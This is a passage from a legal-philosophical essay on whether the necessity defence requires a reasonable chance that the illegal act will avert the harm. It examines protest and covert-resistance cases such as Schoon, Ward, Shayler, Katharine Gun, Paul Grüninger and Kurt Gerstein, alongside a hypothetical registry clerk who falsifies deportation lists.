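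Neither instruction sets a minimum probability of success. Both require defendants to prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more probably true than not, so a defendant has to show that they probably anticipated success on reasonable grounds, but not that success was probable. Still, a person who gives a plan one chance in fifty does not, in ordinary English, anticipate that it will work. A lone forger whose release orders have those odds may be morally justified, since the forger risks nobody else's life, but would have trouble meeting this element in court.

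The outcome of *People v. Gray*, a 1991 New York case, depended on what makes such an expectation reasonable. During the evening rush hour, the city had let cars use the only lane of the Queensboro Bridge reserved for cyclists and pedestrians. On 22 October 1990 members of Transportation Alternatives, a group that promotes cycling and walking, stood on the roadway and ignored a police order to move. Prosecutors charged them with disorderly conduct. The protesters said they were trying to prevent illness and death from traffic fumes, as well as collisions between cars and the cyclists who still used the lane.

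The prosecutors had agreed not to oppose the presentation of a necessity defence if the defendants admitted the facts. But they argued that nobody could reasonably have believed this protest would end either harm. Judge Safer-Espinoza rejected the argument and acquitted all six defendants. She held that defendants must reasonably believe in the causal link, but that the law "does not require certainty of success". She reasoned that if courts insisted on an immediate result, every protester who failed would automatically be judged unreasonable.

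Her evidence that the belief was reasonable was two of the group's earlier campaigns, in both of which civil disobedience had been the last step needed. In 1987 the group had helped defeat Mayor Koch's attempt to ban bicycles from Manhattan streets. During the 1980s it had also campaigned for access to a riverside road in New Jersey. Officials there rebuffed letters and petitions, but allowed access for a three-month trial period after police arrested members for civil disobedience. The trial period went so well that the officials made the arrangement permanent and thanked the group.

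This is sensible evidence, because it concerns the same group using similar tactics on similar officials. But two successes mean little unless we know how many such protests failed, and the judge did not give a number. The burden of proof also helped the defendants. In New York, once defendants have produced some evidence for the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Safer-Espinoza did not have to find that the protest was likely to work, only that the prosecution had not shown the protesters' belief to be unreasonable.

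Another part of her reasoning is weaker. She noted that New York's statute uses "necessary" rather than "sufficient", and concluded that defendants must reasonably believe their act was needed to avoid the harm. Buying a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery, but nobody who buys one can reasonably expect to win. If necessity in this sense were enough, the causal element would exclude very few desperate acts. The record of past campaigns supports her verdict better, because it is evidence that the protest might work.

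New York's highest court took a stricter view later that year in *People v. Craig*, a case about protesters who had occupied a congressman's office in Rochester in 1985 to oppose the US embargo on Nicaragua. Hancock (1991) held that the New York statute, unlike the Model Penal Code, does not refer to the defendant's beliefs. The test is objective, and the occupation failed it because the conduct must be "reasonably calculated to have an actual effect in preventing the harm".

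Lower courts have since applied Hancock's wording to physically obstructive protests. In *People v Cromwell* (2019), decided by the New York Supreme Court, Appellate Term, a man had chained himself to two other people and blocked the entrance to a power plant's construction site for about 38 minutes. He argued that he was slowing construction as well as raising awareness. The judges declined to apply *Gray*'s more lenient approach and upheld his conviction, partly because the plant was at least two years from operating. In *People v Berlin* (2020), the Appellate Term ruled for similar reasons against three people who had spent 16 hours inside an uninstalled section of gas pipe, hoping that the delay and publicity would eventually end the project.

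### What makes the link direct

The federal test requires a direct link between the act and the result, so even a reasonable belief in success can fail it. The leading authority is *United States v. Schoon*. On 4 December 1989, thirty people entered the tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against US involvement in El Salvador. They chanted against the use of tax money in El Salvador, threw fake blood and disrupted the office's work until police arrested them. Three of them appealed their convictions for obstructing the office and disobeying a federal police officer. The trial judge had accepted that they acted solely from humanitarian concern but had refused to let them argue necessity, and they appealed on that ground.

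Boochever (1991), in *United States v. Schoon*, upheld the convictions. He wrote that in traditional necessity cases the illegal act ordinarily averts the harm by itself, as when a prisoner escapes a burning cell or someone demolishes a house to stop a fire from spreading. Obstructing a tax office could not stop killings in El Salvador in that way. It could help only if "another volitional actor not controlled by the protestor" took a further step, which here meant Congress changing its mind.

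Boochever's reason for requiring a causal link resembles the argument from pointless harm in just war theory. He regarded necessity as a utilitarian defence, which lets people commit crimes that do more good than harm. A crime that cannot avert the harm it is aimed at brings society no benefit to outweigh the damage it does. This explains why an act must have some prospect of working, but not why it must work without anyone else's help, since society benefits just as much if Congress ends the harm.

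Boochever went on to rule out the necessity defence for all "indirect civil disobedience", which he defined as breaking a law, or interfering with a policy, that is not itself the object of the protest. His two further reasons were that the mere existence of a lawful policy is not a harm courts can recognise, and that people can always petition Congress instead. Judge Fernandez agreed that the defendants should lose but did not think the court's earlier decisions allowed a blanket exclusion.

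Both further reasons assume a working democracy. Boochever noted that the El Salvador policy did not violate the Constitution and that nobody had shut the protesters out of the process that produced it. He could not have said the same about a deportation office under a dictatorship. But his causal reasoning does not depend on the type of government. If members of the clerk's family splashed paint around a tax office to protest the deportations, the deportations would go on until a ruler decided to end them.

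"Direct" therefore has two meanings in this case law. Disobedience is direct when a person interferes with the law or policy they are protesting, and causation is direct when the act averts the harm by itself. Boochever's example of direct disobedience is the lunch-counter sit-in, in which Black customers and their supporters defied the rule against serving Black people. But the sit-in's causal link to ending segregation at the counter was indirect, because an owner, a judge or a legislature still had to change the rule.

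The court's changes to the opinion bring it closer to covert resistance. In the first version, issued in July 1991, Boochever defined direct disobedience only as protesting against a law by breaking it. A footnote added that if the protesters had hijacked or destroyed a particular shipment of weapons to El Salvador, they would have averted "the precise evil" they were protesting about, though he did not decide whether the defence would apply. The amended opinion drops the footnote but widens the definition to include stopping officials from carrying out a law in a specific instance where a particular harm would otherwise follow. Boochever's new example was a city ordinance that required a suspected carcinogen to be added to the drinking water immediately. People who physically blocked the delivery would be engaged in direct disobedience.

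The clerk's act fits the amended definition better than the original one. The clerk breaks a law about official records, which nobody is protesting, but does so to stop officials from carrying out a deportation order against one family. Under the amended definition, the case would fall outside Boochever's blanket exclusion of indirect disobedience. The clerk could still be convicted, since Boochever did not say that direct disobedience would qualify for the defence.

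### A pipeline valve and the global climate

A shipment of weapons is a small part of a war, so whether destroying it averts the harm depends on whether the harm is the war or the damage those weapons would do. The Washington Court of Appeals had to settle a similar question in *State v. Ward*.

On 11 October 2016 a caller warned the energy company Kinder Morgan that someone was about to close one of its pipeline valves. Kenneth Ward then cut a padlock at the company's site near Burlington, Washington, and closed a valve on the Trans Mountain pipeline. Other activists closed valves in North Dakota, Montana and Minnesota on the same day. Together they temporarily stopped Canadian tar sands oil from flowing into the United States. Ward said he wanted to prevent harm from climate change, to which tar sands oil contributes especially heavily.

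The trial judge excluded all evidence of necessity. Ward's first trial ended without a verdict. At the second, the jury convicted him of burglary but could not agree on the sabotage charge. On appeal, the state argued that he had merely inconvenienced the company's employees briefly, and that it was unreasonable to think this would reduce the harms of climate change.

In *State Of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward*, Mann (2019) held that a jury should have heard the evidence and reversed the conviction. Under Washington's version of the defence, a defendant must reasonably have believed that the crime was necessary to "avoid or minimize" a harm, so partial success is enough. Ward also did not have to prove that he had actually reduced any harm. Like the cyclists in New York, he had offered evidence that civil disobedience had worked before, including in his own campaigns.

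Mann then asked whether the protest was purely symbolic, in which case the judge could properly have excluded the evidence as an invitation to the jury to ignore the law. If Ward was protesting against global warming as a whole, the effect of closing the valve was "so infinitesimal" that it could only be symbolic. But Ward had also named narrower harms, including the danger of tar sands oil and the effects of climate change on Washington State. Closing the valve physically kept some of that oil out of the country, so Mann concluded that the protest was more than symbolic.

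The reasoning is convincing for the oil but not for the local effects. The sea level on Washington's coast depends on emissions from the whole world, so closing one valve affects it no more than it affects the global climate. Even the claim about the oil depends on what happened afterwards. If the company reopened the valve and refineries burned the same oil later, Ward had only delayed the emissions.

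No jury decided whether Ward's act met the test. The Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Ward* records that the Washington Supreme Court refused to review the decision on 4 September 2019, which left Ward free to present the defence at a new trial. But he pleaded guilty to misdemeanour trespass in December 2020 (Associated Press, 2020). He had already served two days in jail and done 30 days of community service, and he received no further sentence. His lawyers said he still believed in the defence.

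The state's highest court approved Mann's approach to causation the following year. *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (Owens, 2021) concerned George Taylor, a minister who had protested on railway tracks in Spokane against coal and oil trains. Like Ward, he had to show only that he was trying to avoid or reduce the harm. Taylor had chosen a time when no trains were due and had held up the rail yard for 45 minutes. His protest therefore came much less close than Ward's to physically stopping the fuel, but the court still allowed him to put the defence to a jury.

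### How the description of the harm affects the result

In each of these cases, the act can look effective or futile depending on how broadly one describes the harm. The table compares four acts.

| Act | Effect on the broadly described harm | Effect on a narrower harm |
|---|---|---|
| Occupying a tax office | Does not stop the killings in El Salvador unless Congress acts | The protest itself stops no narrower harm |
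| Destroying a weapons shipment | Probably changes little in the war | Prevents the damage those weapons would have done |
| Closing a pipeline valve | Has a negligible effect on global warming | Stops or delays the burning of the oil in that pipe |
| Leaving a family off the list | Does not end the deportations | Keeps that family from deportation if nobody notices |

Defence lawyers can take advantage of this. Rausch (2019), in *The Necessity Defense and Climate Change*, advises them to present a case as direct civil disobedience where possible, and the defendant's activity as directly related to halting climate change. When writing, Rausch knew of no climate defendant who had won a complete acquittal on grounds of necessity.

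A narrow description of the harm can be legitimate. The clerk intends to save a particular family, and it would be odd to call the omission futile because the other families remain in danger. A rescuer who pulls one person out of a burning house has averted a harm even if everyone else inside dies. But a defendant who describes the harm narrowly to prove that the act would work should have to use the same description when comparing the harm with the crime.

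Mann did not hold Ward to this. Mann relied on the oil in the pipe to decide that the protest was more than symbolic, but compared the break-in with the harms of global climate change to decide whether Ward had chosen the lesser evil. On the sliding scale, which multiplies the chance of success by the harm averted, this combines the high chance of averting the narrow harm with the huge benefit of averting the broad one. The fair comparison is between the burglary and the damage avoided by stopping the oil while the valve was shut. Ward might still have won on that comparison, but it is much closer than the one the court made.

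The clerk has no such difficulty, since deporting even one family is far worse than making a false entry in a register. But the clerk's description of the harm has to account for what the authority will do next. If the deportation office has a quota to fill, "this family's deportation" would be too narrow, because it leaves out the family that would be deported instead.

### Effects that depend on other people

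The courts also disagree about acts that succeed only if somebody else responds. In *Schoon*, relying on another person's response was enough to defeat the defence, while in *Gray* the judge counted the expected response of city officials in the protesters' favour. The New York courts that followed *Craig* gave no weight to hopes that publicity or delay would lead somebody to cancel a project. Mann took an intermediate position in *Ward*, basing the decision on the physical stoppage but also treating expert testimony about the political effects of civil disobedience as relevant to whether Ward's belief was reasonable.

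A simple case suggests that Boochever's rule is too broad. A passer-by sees flames in a warehouse where people are sleeping and breaks into the locked office next door to phone the fire brigade. The break-in helps only because firefighters, whom the passer-by does not control, decide to come. Hardly anyone would deny the passer-by a necessity defence, and it would be strange to allow it only to people who fight the fire themselves.

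Firefighters respond to a call more reliably than Congress responds to fake blood in a tax office, which suggests that the real issue is how predictable the response is. If so, directness is one aspect of the chance of success, not a separate requirement. The more the result depends on undecided people, the stronger the evidence a defendant needs about what they will do. The cyclists had some such evidence, and the protesters in Tucson would have needed much more.

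Boochever might reply that predictability does not matter when the other person is a legislator. A legislature is entitled to decide for itself, and courts would be rewarding pressure on it if they acquitted people whose crimes had changed its policy. This is a serious argument in a democracy, but it concerns legitimate authority rather than causation, since it would apply equally if the protest were certain to work.

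Cohan gives reasons to doubt that courts can distinguish direct from indirect disobedience consistently. People who block a road to stop logging trucks break a neutral traffic law, which makes their disobedience look indirect, but they also physically stop the logging. Rosa Parks's disobedience was direct because she broke the segregation ordinance itself by refusing to give up her bus seat. Writers have classed the Freedom Riders' protest as indirect because police arrested them for trespass, although the Riders opposed the same kind of segregation. Their campaign succeeded through the decisions of federal officials. Under Boochever's rule, a court that classed their disobedience as indirect would have had to deny them the defence, however well they had predicted those decisions.

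### Sabotage, false records and leaks

Suppose two employees of a deportation office act in secret to save the families on the deportation list. A mechanic disables the trucks the night before a deportation. An archivist copies the deportation plans and sends them anonymously to a newspaper.

The mechanic's act resembles Boochever's shipment of weapons. If the trucks cannot move and the office has no others, the families stay where they are, at least for that day. The mechanic does not have to persuade anyone. The causal question is about practical matters, such as whether another mechanic will find the fault before morning and how quickly the office can hire replacement trucks.

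The archivist's leak can work only through a chain of decisions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the editor prints the plans, a 50 per cent chance of a large public protest if they are printed, and a 30 per cent chance that the government calls off the deportations if there is a protest. The leak then has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding by this route (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). The chance would be lower still if success also depended on another person whose cooperation was uncertain.

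Under the reasoning in *Schoon*, the leak would lack a direct causal link even if all those decisions were almost certain. Under *Gray*, however, the archivist could try to show that similar leaks had stopped similar plans. English judges looked for a similar link when David Shayler, a former intelligence officer, raised necessity after disclosing secret documents.

Some leaks have a much shorter causal chain. If the archivist warns a family that the police will come for it at dawn, the warning works only if the family acts on it. But the family has every reason to leave at once, and nobody has to persuade an editor, the public or a government. This leak is closer to the call to the fire brigade than to the protest in Tucson. A court that excluded the defence because the warning depended on "another volitional actor" would be treating the family's decision to flee as just as uncertain as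 a vote in Congress.

The clerk's omission does not physically stop anything. It works as long as other officials keep following the list as they always have and collect only the families named on it. The clerk does not have to change their minds. Deception of this kind can have a very reliable causal link because it depends on other people's habits instead of their consent, but the link fails as soon as one of them looks more closely.

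The clerk and the archivist would have different evidence that their expectations were reasonable. Leaks become public, so the archivist can point to earlier ones and what followed, although famous leaks are probably more successful than most. Secret omissions that work leave no public trace, so the clerk's best evidence would be the families from previous months who are still at home. That evidence would be more persuasive than anything the cyclists had, but to use it in court the clerk would have to confess to every earlier omission and reveal where those families are.

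## How courts have judged secret acts of resistance

Courts hear about secret resistance only when the authority discovers it or the resister admits it. The few decisions come from very different settings. English judges have considered leaks from the intelligence agencies, a Swiss court has posthumously cleared a police commander, and German tribunals have judged people who said they had worked for the Nazi state in order to obstruct it. Hardly any of these judges treated the chance of success as a separate question. They usually considered it while discussing another issue, such as how close the danger was or whether the resister should have resigned.

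### David Shayler and the missing incident

David Shayler worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, from November 1991 to October 1996. By August 1997 he was in contact with journalists at *The Mail on Sunday* and appears to have given them documents he had taken from the service. The newspaper later returned about 30 of these to government lawyers. On 23 August he left for the Netherlands. The next day the newspaper published an article under his name and other articles based on his information. It paid him a substantial sum. Like Snowden, he needed secrecy only until the information was published.

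Shayler returned three years later to face charges under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it a crime for former MI5 officers to disclose security information without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. His lawyers argued necessity, on the grounds that he believed MI5 was so badly run that members of the public would be killed or injured unless somebody exposed its failings.

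Lord Woolf, the Lord Chief Justice, set out the requirements of the defence in the Court of Appeal's *R v Shayler* (2001). He extracted three ingredients from earlier cases:

1. The defendant acted only to prevent a greater evil.
2. The evil threatened the defendant, or people for whom the defendant was responsible or for whom the situation made the defendant responsible.
3. The act was reasonable and proportionate to the evil avoided.

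The evil normally has to be death or serious injury, and it has to be imminent. Woolf explained the second ingredient, which concerns who is threatened, with the example of someone who threatens to blow up a building unless the defendant commits a crime. The defendant may never have met the people inside, but having to choose makes the defendant responsible for them. They need not be named if they can be described by reference to the threatened action, here as whoever would be in the building when the bomb exploded.

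American federal courts require a reasonable expectation that the act will avert the harm. None of Woolf's three ingredients includes this requirement. The first concerns the defendant's purpose, so the prospect of success can matter only under the third, on the argument that a pointless crime is not a reasonable response.

The trial judge had ruled that the Act excluded this kind of necessity. Woolf disagreed, but he held that it was not available to Shayler, who could not identify any incident that was going to endanger the public. Shayler was complaining about MI5's past conduct and hoped that publicity would get the service reformed. Woolf thought that without a specific incident, a court could not test whether the matter was urgent enough to justify breaking the law or weigh the disclosure against the harm, and could identify the people at risk only with hindsight. He concluded that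 there was "no close nexus between his disclosure and the possible injury".

Woolf said that a kidnapped spy could almost certainly rely on the defence if his kidnappers threatened to murder his wife or child unless he revealed top-secret information. He put Shayler at the other end of the spectrum, with the disillusioned agent who says that someone, somewhere, might one day suffer if the agent keeps quiet.

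He never asked how likely the articles were to improve MI5, or how many lives a better MI5 would save. But someone who cannot say what harm is coming cannot estimate the chance of averting it. On the sliding scale, the required chance of success depends on how much harm the act would avert, and Shayler could estimate neither the harm nor his chance of averting it.

An act may have poor prospects even when the harm it is meant to prevent is specific. The kidnapped spy knows exactly who is in danger, but giving up the secrets saves his family only if the kidnappers keep their word. In *Schoon*, Boochever held that an act fails the causal test if it averts the harm only through another person's decision, which in that case was Congress's. The spy's disclosure also depends on someone else's decision, and a kidnapper is less trustworthy than Congress, yet Woolf treated it as the clearest case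 for the defence.

Woolf's test also excludes some people who have excellent evidence. Suppose a mechanic at a bus company knows from years of records that a cheap brake part causes about one fatal crash a year in a fleet of a thousand buses. The mechanic cannot say which bus will crash or when, but can estimate the harm, and the benefit of replacing the part, better than most defendants. Secretly leaking the records to the safety regulator might have a high chance of success and still fail the test because the mechanic cannot point to a specific incident. Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty point out in *Necessity, Non-Violent Direct Activism, and the Stansted 15* that the Court of Appeal suggested in a 2009 case that a general risk of death or serious injury might be enough, but only in limited circumstances.

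The judgment also describes what Shayler could have done lawfully. Senior judges acting as commissioners reviewed the warrants for bugging and telephone tapping, a committee of Parliament examined the services' policies, and a staff counsellor heard employees' concerns. If an official had refused to let him take his concerns to a commissioner, he could have challenged the refusal in court. Shayler's lawyer said that he could give evidence of a specific warning not to raise issues with the counsellor. Woolf replied that such a warning could hardly have affected him after he had left the service.

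Woolf accepted that officials would probably never have authorised disclosures to the press. The official channels could still have served Shayler's stated aim of a better MI5, since he did not need a newspaper article if a commissioner could bring about the reforms. But Woolf gave no evidence of how often complaints through these channels had led to changes. A fair comparison would require evidence of how likely both the leak and the official channels were to bring about reform.

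In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed Shayler's further appeal. Lord Bingham did not endorse everything the Court of Appeal had said about necessity, but he saw no need to explore the subject because Shayler's case was so far from satisfying the defence. A jury convicted Shayler later that year, and he received a six-month prison sentence.

### The link between the threat and the act

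The phrase "close nexus" came from an earlier case that used it differently. In the summer of 1996 a group of Shiite Muslims from southern Iraq were living in Sudan. Most were fugitives from Saddam Hussein's regime, and one was under sentence of death. They had overstayed their permission to be there and feared being sent back to Iraq to be tortured and executed. After failing to leave on false passports, they secretly planned to hijack an aircraft. On 27 August they boarded a Sudanese airliner with plastic knives and mustard bottles that they later disguised as grenades. They forced the crew to fly to Stansted, north of London, where they released everyone and surrendered after eight hours of negotiation.

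The trial judge refused to let the jury consider necessity. He thought the danger was too remote because five things had to happen before anyone died:

1. The Sudanese authorities had to detect the fugitives.
2. They had to decide to arrest them and not take a bribe.
3. They had to choose deportation over a month's notice to leave.
4. They had to carry out the deportation.
5. The Iraqi authorities had to execute the fugitives on arrival.

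The trial judge held that the law required a connection so close that the crime was "virtually a spontaneous reaction" to the danger. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Abdul-Hussain* (1998), Lord Justice Rose ruled that this was too strict. The law requires a close nexus between an imminent threat and the crime, but defendants don't have to wait until the threat is about to be carried out. Rose wrote that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, a court could not have refused her the defence merely because the Gestapo had not yet knocked on her door. He quashed the hijackers' convictions because a jury should have considered their defence.

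The nexus in *Abdul-Hussain* therefore runs from the threat to the crime, whereas the causal nexus in American law runs from the crime to averting the harm. To show the difference, let *q*₀ be the chance that the harm happens if the person does nothing, and *q*₁ the chance that it happens if the person acts. The act reduces the chance of harm by *q*₀ − *q*₁.

The trial judge's five steps concern only *q*₀. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of execution would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵), which is less than certain but still terrifying. How much the crime would help also depends on *q*₁. Suppose Anne Frank had stolen a car with an empty fuel tank. The Gestapo would have been just as close and her fear just as great, so the link between threat and act would have been just as strong. But the theft would have achieved nothing, because *q*₁ would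 have equalled *q*₀.

Rose's test covers such a case, if at all, through its requirement that the crime be "a reasonable and proportionate response" to the danger. He did not apply this requirement to the hijackers. The prosecution had not argued that the hijacking was disproportionate, and he expressed no view on whether escaping from Sudan justified terrifying the passengers.

The plan's chance of success did come up in the argument about one defendant, Maged Naji. He told police that he had opposed the plan because he expected someone to betray it. The trial judge held that Naji could not rely on the pressure he was under during the flight, because he had boarded the plane knowing that others would attempt a hijacking with "a substantial risk of failing". Naji's lawyer replied that knowing the plan would probably fail did not deprive him of the defence. The Court of Appeal saw no reason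 to treat him differently from the other defendants. Poor odds were not enough to keep his defence from a jury, though the court did not say that they never matter.

This leniency makes more sense given the kind of defence the judges had in mind. According to Rose, the danger must operate on the defendant's mind so as to "overbear his will". English lawyers call this duress of circumstances. Cammiss and colleagues classify it as an excuse, while pure necessity is a justification based on a choice between evils. Woolf acknowledged in *Shayler* that courts had largely ignored or blurred the distinction.

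The distinction matters a great deal for the success condition. A terrified person who grabs at a hopeless means of escape may deserve to be excused because fear stops people from calculating. The registry clerk is calculating with some care and so needs a justification, and it is fair to ask someone who claims one whether the plan was any good. Pure necessity would also suit the clerk better because, according to Cammiss and colleagues, it does not require an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

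When Woolf borrowed the word "nexus" three years later, he applied it to the link between Shayler's disclosure and possible injuries to the public, which is closer to the American use. He did not remark on the change, and he did not need to choose between the two links because Shayler's case was weak on both. Nobody could say when the harm would come or how the articles would prevent it.

### Katharine Gun's leak

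Katharine Gun's case was much stronger on the first link. Gun was a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Early in 2003 she saw an email in which an official at the US National Security Agency asked for help spying on members of the United Nations Security Council, which was considering a resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq. She secretly passed a copy to a friend with contacts in the press, and *The Observer* published it on 2 March. She confessed to her employers within days and said she had acted to prevent a war. The invasion began on 20 March.

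Gun could name the event she was trying to prevent, say roughly when it would happen, and describe the people at risk as those the invasion would kill. Her difficulty was the second link, between the leak and preventing the war, because it depended on several decisions. Security Council members had to be angry enough to withhold their support, the British government had to refuse to fight without it, and the United States had to give up an invasion it could carry out alone, which was very unlikely. Council members may well have been likely to withhold support, since Washington and London abandoned the resolution for lack of votes, although they had been struggling to find votes before the leak.

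If Gun had the narrower aim of keeping Britain out of the war, the leak would have had a better chance of success, because it did not need to change any minds in Washington. But the benefit would also have been smaller, because American forces would still have invaded. As with the oil in Ward's pipeline, she could not claim both the better odds of the narrow aim and the larger benefit of the broad one.

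Prosecutors charged Gun under the same section of the Official Secrets Act as Shayler. Her lawyers planned to argue necessity and asked to see the government's legal advice on the war. On 25 February 2004, at the start of her trial, the prosecution offered no evidence, and she went free. The government said prosecutors could not disprove the defence of necessity on the facts of her case. Many commentators suspected that ministers wanted to keep the legal advice secret.

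Even if the official explanation is correct, the outcome is weak evidence about whether a leak like Gun's has a reasonable chance of success. In England, as in New York, the prosecution must disprove necessity. Prosecutors may conclude that they cannot do this even if they don't think the leak would probably have worked.

Three weeks later the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, summarised the defence in a written answer in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. His summary covers the imminent danger, the defendant's responsibility for the people threatened, the need to do no more than is reasonably necessary, and proportionality. Its closest reference to a chance of success is the description of a threat that "may be avoided by the defendant taking action". Read literally, this wording would include an act with a very small chance of working.

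Open protesters have fared worse before English judges, even when their acts plainly worked. Cammiss and colleagues report that people who took direct action against the same war failed with a necessity defence in the House of Lords in 2006. They also describe the Stansted 15, who on 28 March 2017 cut through the airport's fence and locked themselves around the nose wheel of an aircraft that the government had chartered to deport 60 people to West Africa. The flight did not leave, so the protesters had the physical effect that Gun lacked. They also named particular detainees whom they believed to be in danger of death or serious injury, which gave them the precise harm that Shayler lacked.

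The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in 2021 because the prosecution had used the wrong offence, but it rejected their necessity defence. It regarded the protest as a political act that should have taken a conventional form in a functioning democracy. Cammiss and colleagues argue that this reasoning effectively bars the defence for anyone who takes direct action, and that it overlooks an earlier ruling that allows mixed motives as long as one is to prevent death or serious injury.

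On this approach, an act's success does not help the defendant if the judges think its purpose was political. A covert resister may have an advantage here. The clerk's omission would be hard to describe as political protest, because the clerk is not trying to communicate anything. But the House of Lords said in the 2006 case that protesters who accept their punishment can expect some restraint from prosecutors and judges. A person who hoped never to be caught has a weaker claim to that restraint.

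### Paul Grüninger's false entry dates

The clerk's closest counterpart in the case law is Paul Grüninger, who commanded the police in the Swiss canton of St Gallen, on the Austrian border. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and by that summer large numbers of Jewish refugees were crossing the Rhine. Fuchs, in *Menschlichkeit an der Grenze* ("Humanity at the Border"), quotes Grüninger as telling a conference of police directors in Bern on 17 August that humanitarian grounds ruled out turning refugees away, and that they would just enter illegally if Switzerland tried. The federal government closed the border anyway within two days.

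Grüninger continued to let people in, mainly by recording refugees as having arrived before the closure. According to Fuchs, Grüninger and the local Jewish refugee agency kept the totals steady by replacing the papers of refugees who had already travelled on to other countries with the backdated papers in the agency's files. Grüninger's immediate superior supported him at first, so the deception was aimed mainly at the federal authorities in Bern.

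In January 1939 those authorities began asking why so many refugees were still arriving. The canton suspended Grüninger at the end of March and dismissed him in May. According to *Paul Grüninger*, a short history by the Staatsarchiv St.Gallen, the cantonal archive, the district court convicted him on 23 December 1940 of breach of official duty and forgery, and fined him 300 francs. Yad Vashem's *The Courage to Defy* says the judges recognised his altruistic motives but held that a state employee had to follow instructions. On that reasoning, it would not have mattered how many people the false dates saved.

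The same district court reopened the case 23 years after Grüninger's death and acquitted him on 30 November 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Finally Clear Rescuer of WWII Jews* (1995) does not give the judges' legal reasoning. It quotes Grüninger's biographer, Stefan Keller, who took the ruling to mean that officials are personally responsible for their actions and cannot simply say they were following orders. On that reading, the acquittal rejected the earlier court's view of obedience but did not settle how likely a rescue must be to succeed.

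By 1995 the judges knew what had happened to the Jews who stayed in Austria, so they may have judged the rescue by its results. The legal historian Lukas Gschwend suggests a standard that avoids this. In *Rehabilitation of "offenders"* (2014), he argues that a modern court can properly ask whether an earlier court applied the law of its own time correctly, and that Grüninger's case was suitable for such a review. The review should then also use the information Grüninger had. He could not have foreseen the death camps, but Fuchs notes that refugees told border guards what they were fleeing, and that Swiss newspapers described conditions in the concentration camps. That was enough to show that sending people back put them in grave danger.

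Grüninger helped individual refugees without changing the policy. The border remained closed, and guards continued to turn people away. But for a family already on Swiss soil, a false date could remove most of the danger it faced for as long as the authorities accepted the papers.

The number of people he saved is much less clear. The cantonal archive puts it at several hundred, Fuchs at more than 2,000, and the Los Angeles Times at as many as 3,000. These estimates cover everyone he helped, by any means. Fuchs reports that the court treated only 21 cases of backdating as proven. If a court had required Grüninger to show success on a large scale, his skill at hiding it would have counted against him.

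Switzerland later replaced case-by-case examination with a federal law, in force from 1 January 2004, that annulled as a class the convictions of people who had helped refugees during the Nazi period. According to a report by the Swiss Parliament, individual decisions were needed only to establish whether the law covered a particular conviction. Helpers could therefore have their convictions annulled without anyone reconstructing their chances of success.

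### Doctors who stayed in the killing programme

Grüninger's false entries helped refugees without sending anyone else to their death. But in 1949 the Supreme Court for the British Zone, the highest criminal court in British-occupied Germany, heard the cases of doctors whose actions had contributed to patients' deaths. The doctors had worked in or supervised psychiatric hospitals when the Nazi regime was killing disabled and mentally ill patients. Officials in Berlin selected patients from forms that the hospitals filled in, and sent back lists of those to be transported to the gas chambers.

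Some doctors saved patients by taking them off the lists, for example by describing them as useful workers, and let the rest be sent to their deaths. They argued in their defence that they had stayed in their posts to save those they could. If they had refused, they said, the regime would have brought in willing doctors and all the patients on the lists would have died.

The court did not accept that this justified what the doctors had done. It reasoned that human lives cannot be weighed against each other by number, so nobody has a right to help kill some innocent people to save others. But it recognised that the doctors had faced a conflict of duties that the law did not provide for. It held that a doctor who had taken part solely to save as many patients as possible, and who had no other way of saving them, could be exempt from punishment, although taking part was still wrong.

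Partial success therefore mattered, but only to punishment. The judges gave weight to the fact that taking part saved people who would otherwise have died, and did not expect the doctors to have stopped the programme. This required comparing what happened with what would have happened if the doctor had refused.

That comparison also applies to the clerk, whose position then looks harder to defend. Suppose the registry lists a hundred families every month. By staying, the clerk saves one family that a replacement would have listed, but also draws up the list that officials use to deport the other ninety-nine. If the replacement would have listed all hundred, the only effect of the clerk's staying is that one family is saved. On the German court's reasoning, however, the clerk has still taken part in deporting ninety-nine families, and saving one does not justify that.

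Someone who thinks only consequences matter will reply that the clerk has nothing to answer for, since the ninety-nine families would have been deported anyway. But people can easily claim that someone else would have taken their place, and the claim is hard to check. Even if it is true of each person, it may not be true of the whole group. The regime could replace one doctor who refused, but might have struggled to replace half the psychiatrists in Germany. If every doctor reasoned that refusal was useless because somebody else would do the work, their combined cooperation kept the programme running. A doctor estimating the prospects of refusal should therefore ask how many colleagues might refuse too, which secrecy makes difficult to find out.

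### Kurt Gerstein and the poison gas

Kurt Gerstein was an engineer and devout Protestant whom the Nazis imprisoned in the 1930s for opposing them. He later joined the SS, he said, to find out what it was doing. As an officer in its hygiene service, he dealt with Zyklon B, a pesticide that the SS also used in gas chambers. In August 1942 he witnessed a mass gassing at the Belzec extermination camp. On the train back he told a Swedish diplomat what he had seen, and he tried and failed to tell the Pope's representative in Berlin. He kept ordering Zyklon B for the camps, but said he had arranged for some consignments to be destroyed or used for disinfection. He died in a French prison in July 1945, apparently by suicide.

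In August 1950 a denazification tribunal in Tübingen considered Gerstein's case. Such tribunals classified people by their responsibility for the Nazi regime rather than trying them for crimes. The tribunal accepted that Gerstein had resisted and taken serious risks, and for that reason did not class him as a major offender. But it placed him in the next category down and refused to clear him.

The court gave two reasons that bear on the chance of success. It said Gerstein must have known that one person could not stop the extermination, and that making small quantities of the gas unusable would not save even some of the victims. It also said he had not exhausted the possibilities open to him, and should have found a way to keep out of the operation after what he had seen at Belzec.

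The first reason may well be correct about the gas. Striking a patient's name off a transport list could save that patient, but destroying a canister of poison saves someone only if the killers run short. Losing one delivery changes nothing if a camp has three months' supply and can order more, but it might delay the killing for days if the store is empty. Gerstein's sabotage could have saved lives only if the store was empty, and he would have needed to know about the camps' stocks to tell whether it was.

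The historian Saul Friedländer, in his biography of Gerstein, objected that the tribunal had in effect condemned him because his efforts were useless. Friedländer thought they were useless mainly because Gerstein was almost alone, and that if many people had acted as he did, they could have saved large numbers. On this view, the passivity of other Germans lowered Gerstein's chances and then counted against him. The objection resembles the complaint that the success condition favours the strong, except that here bystanders, rather than the aggressor, lower the resister's chances.

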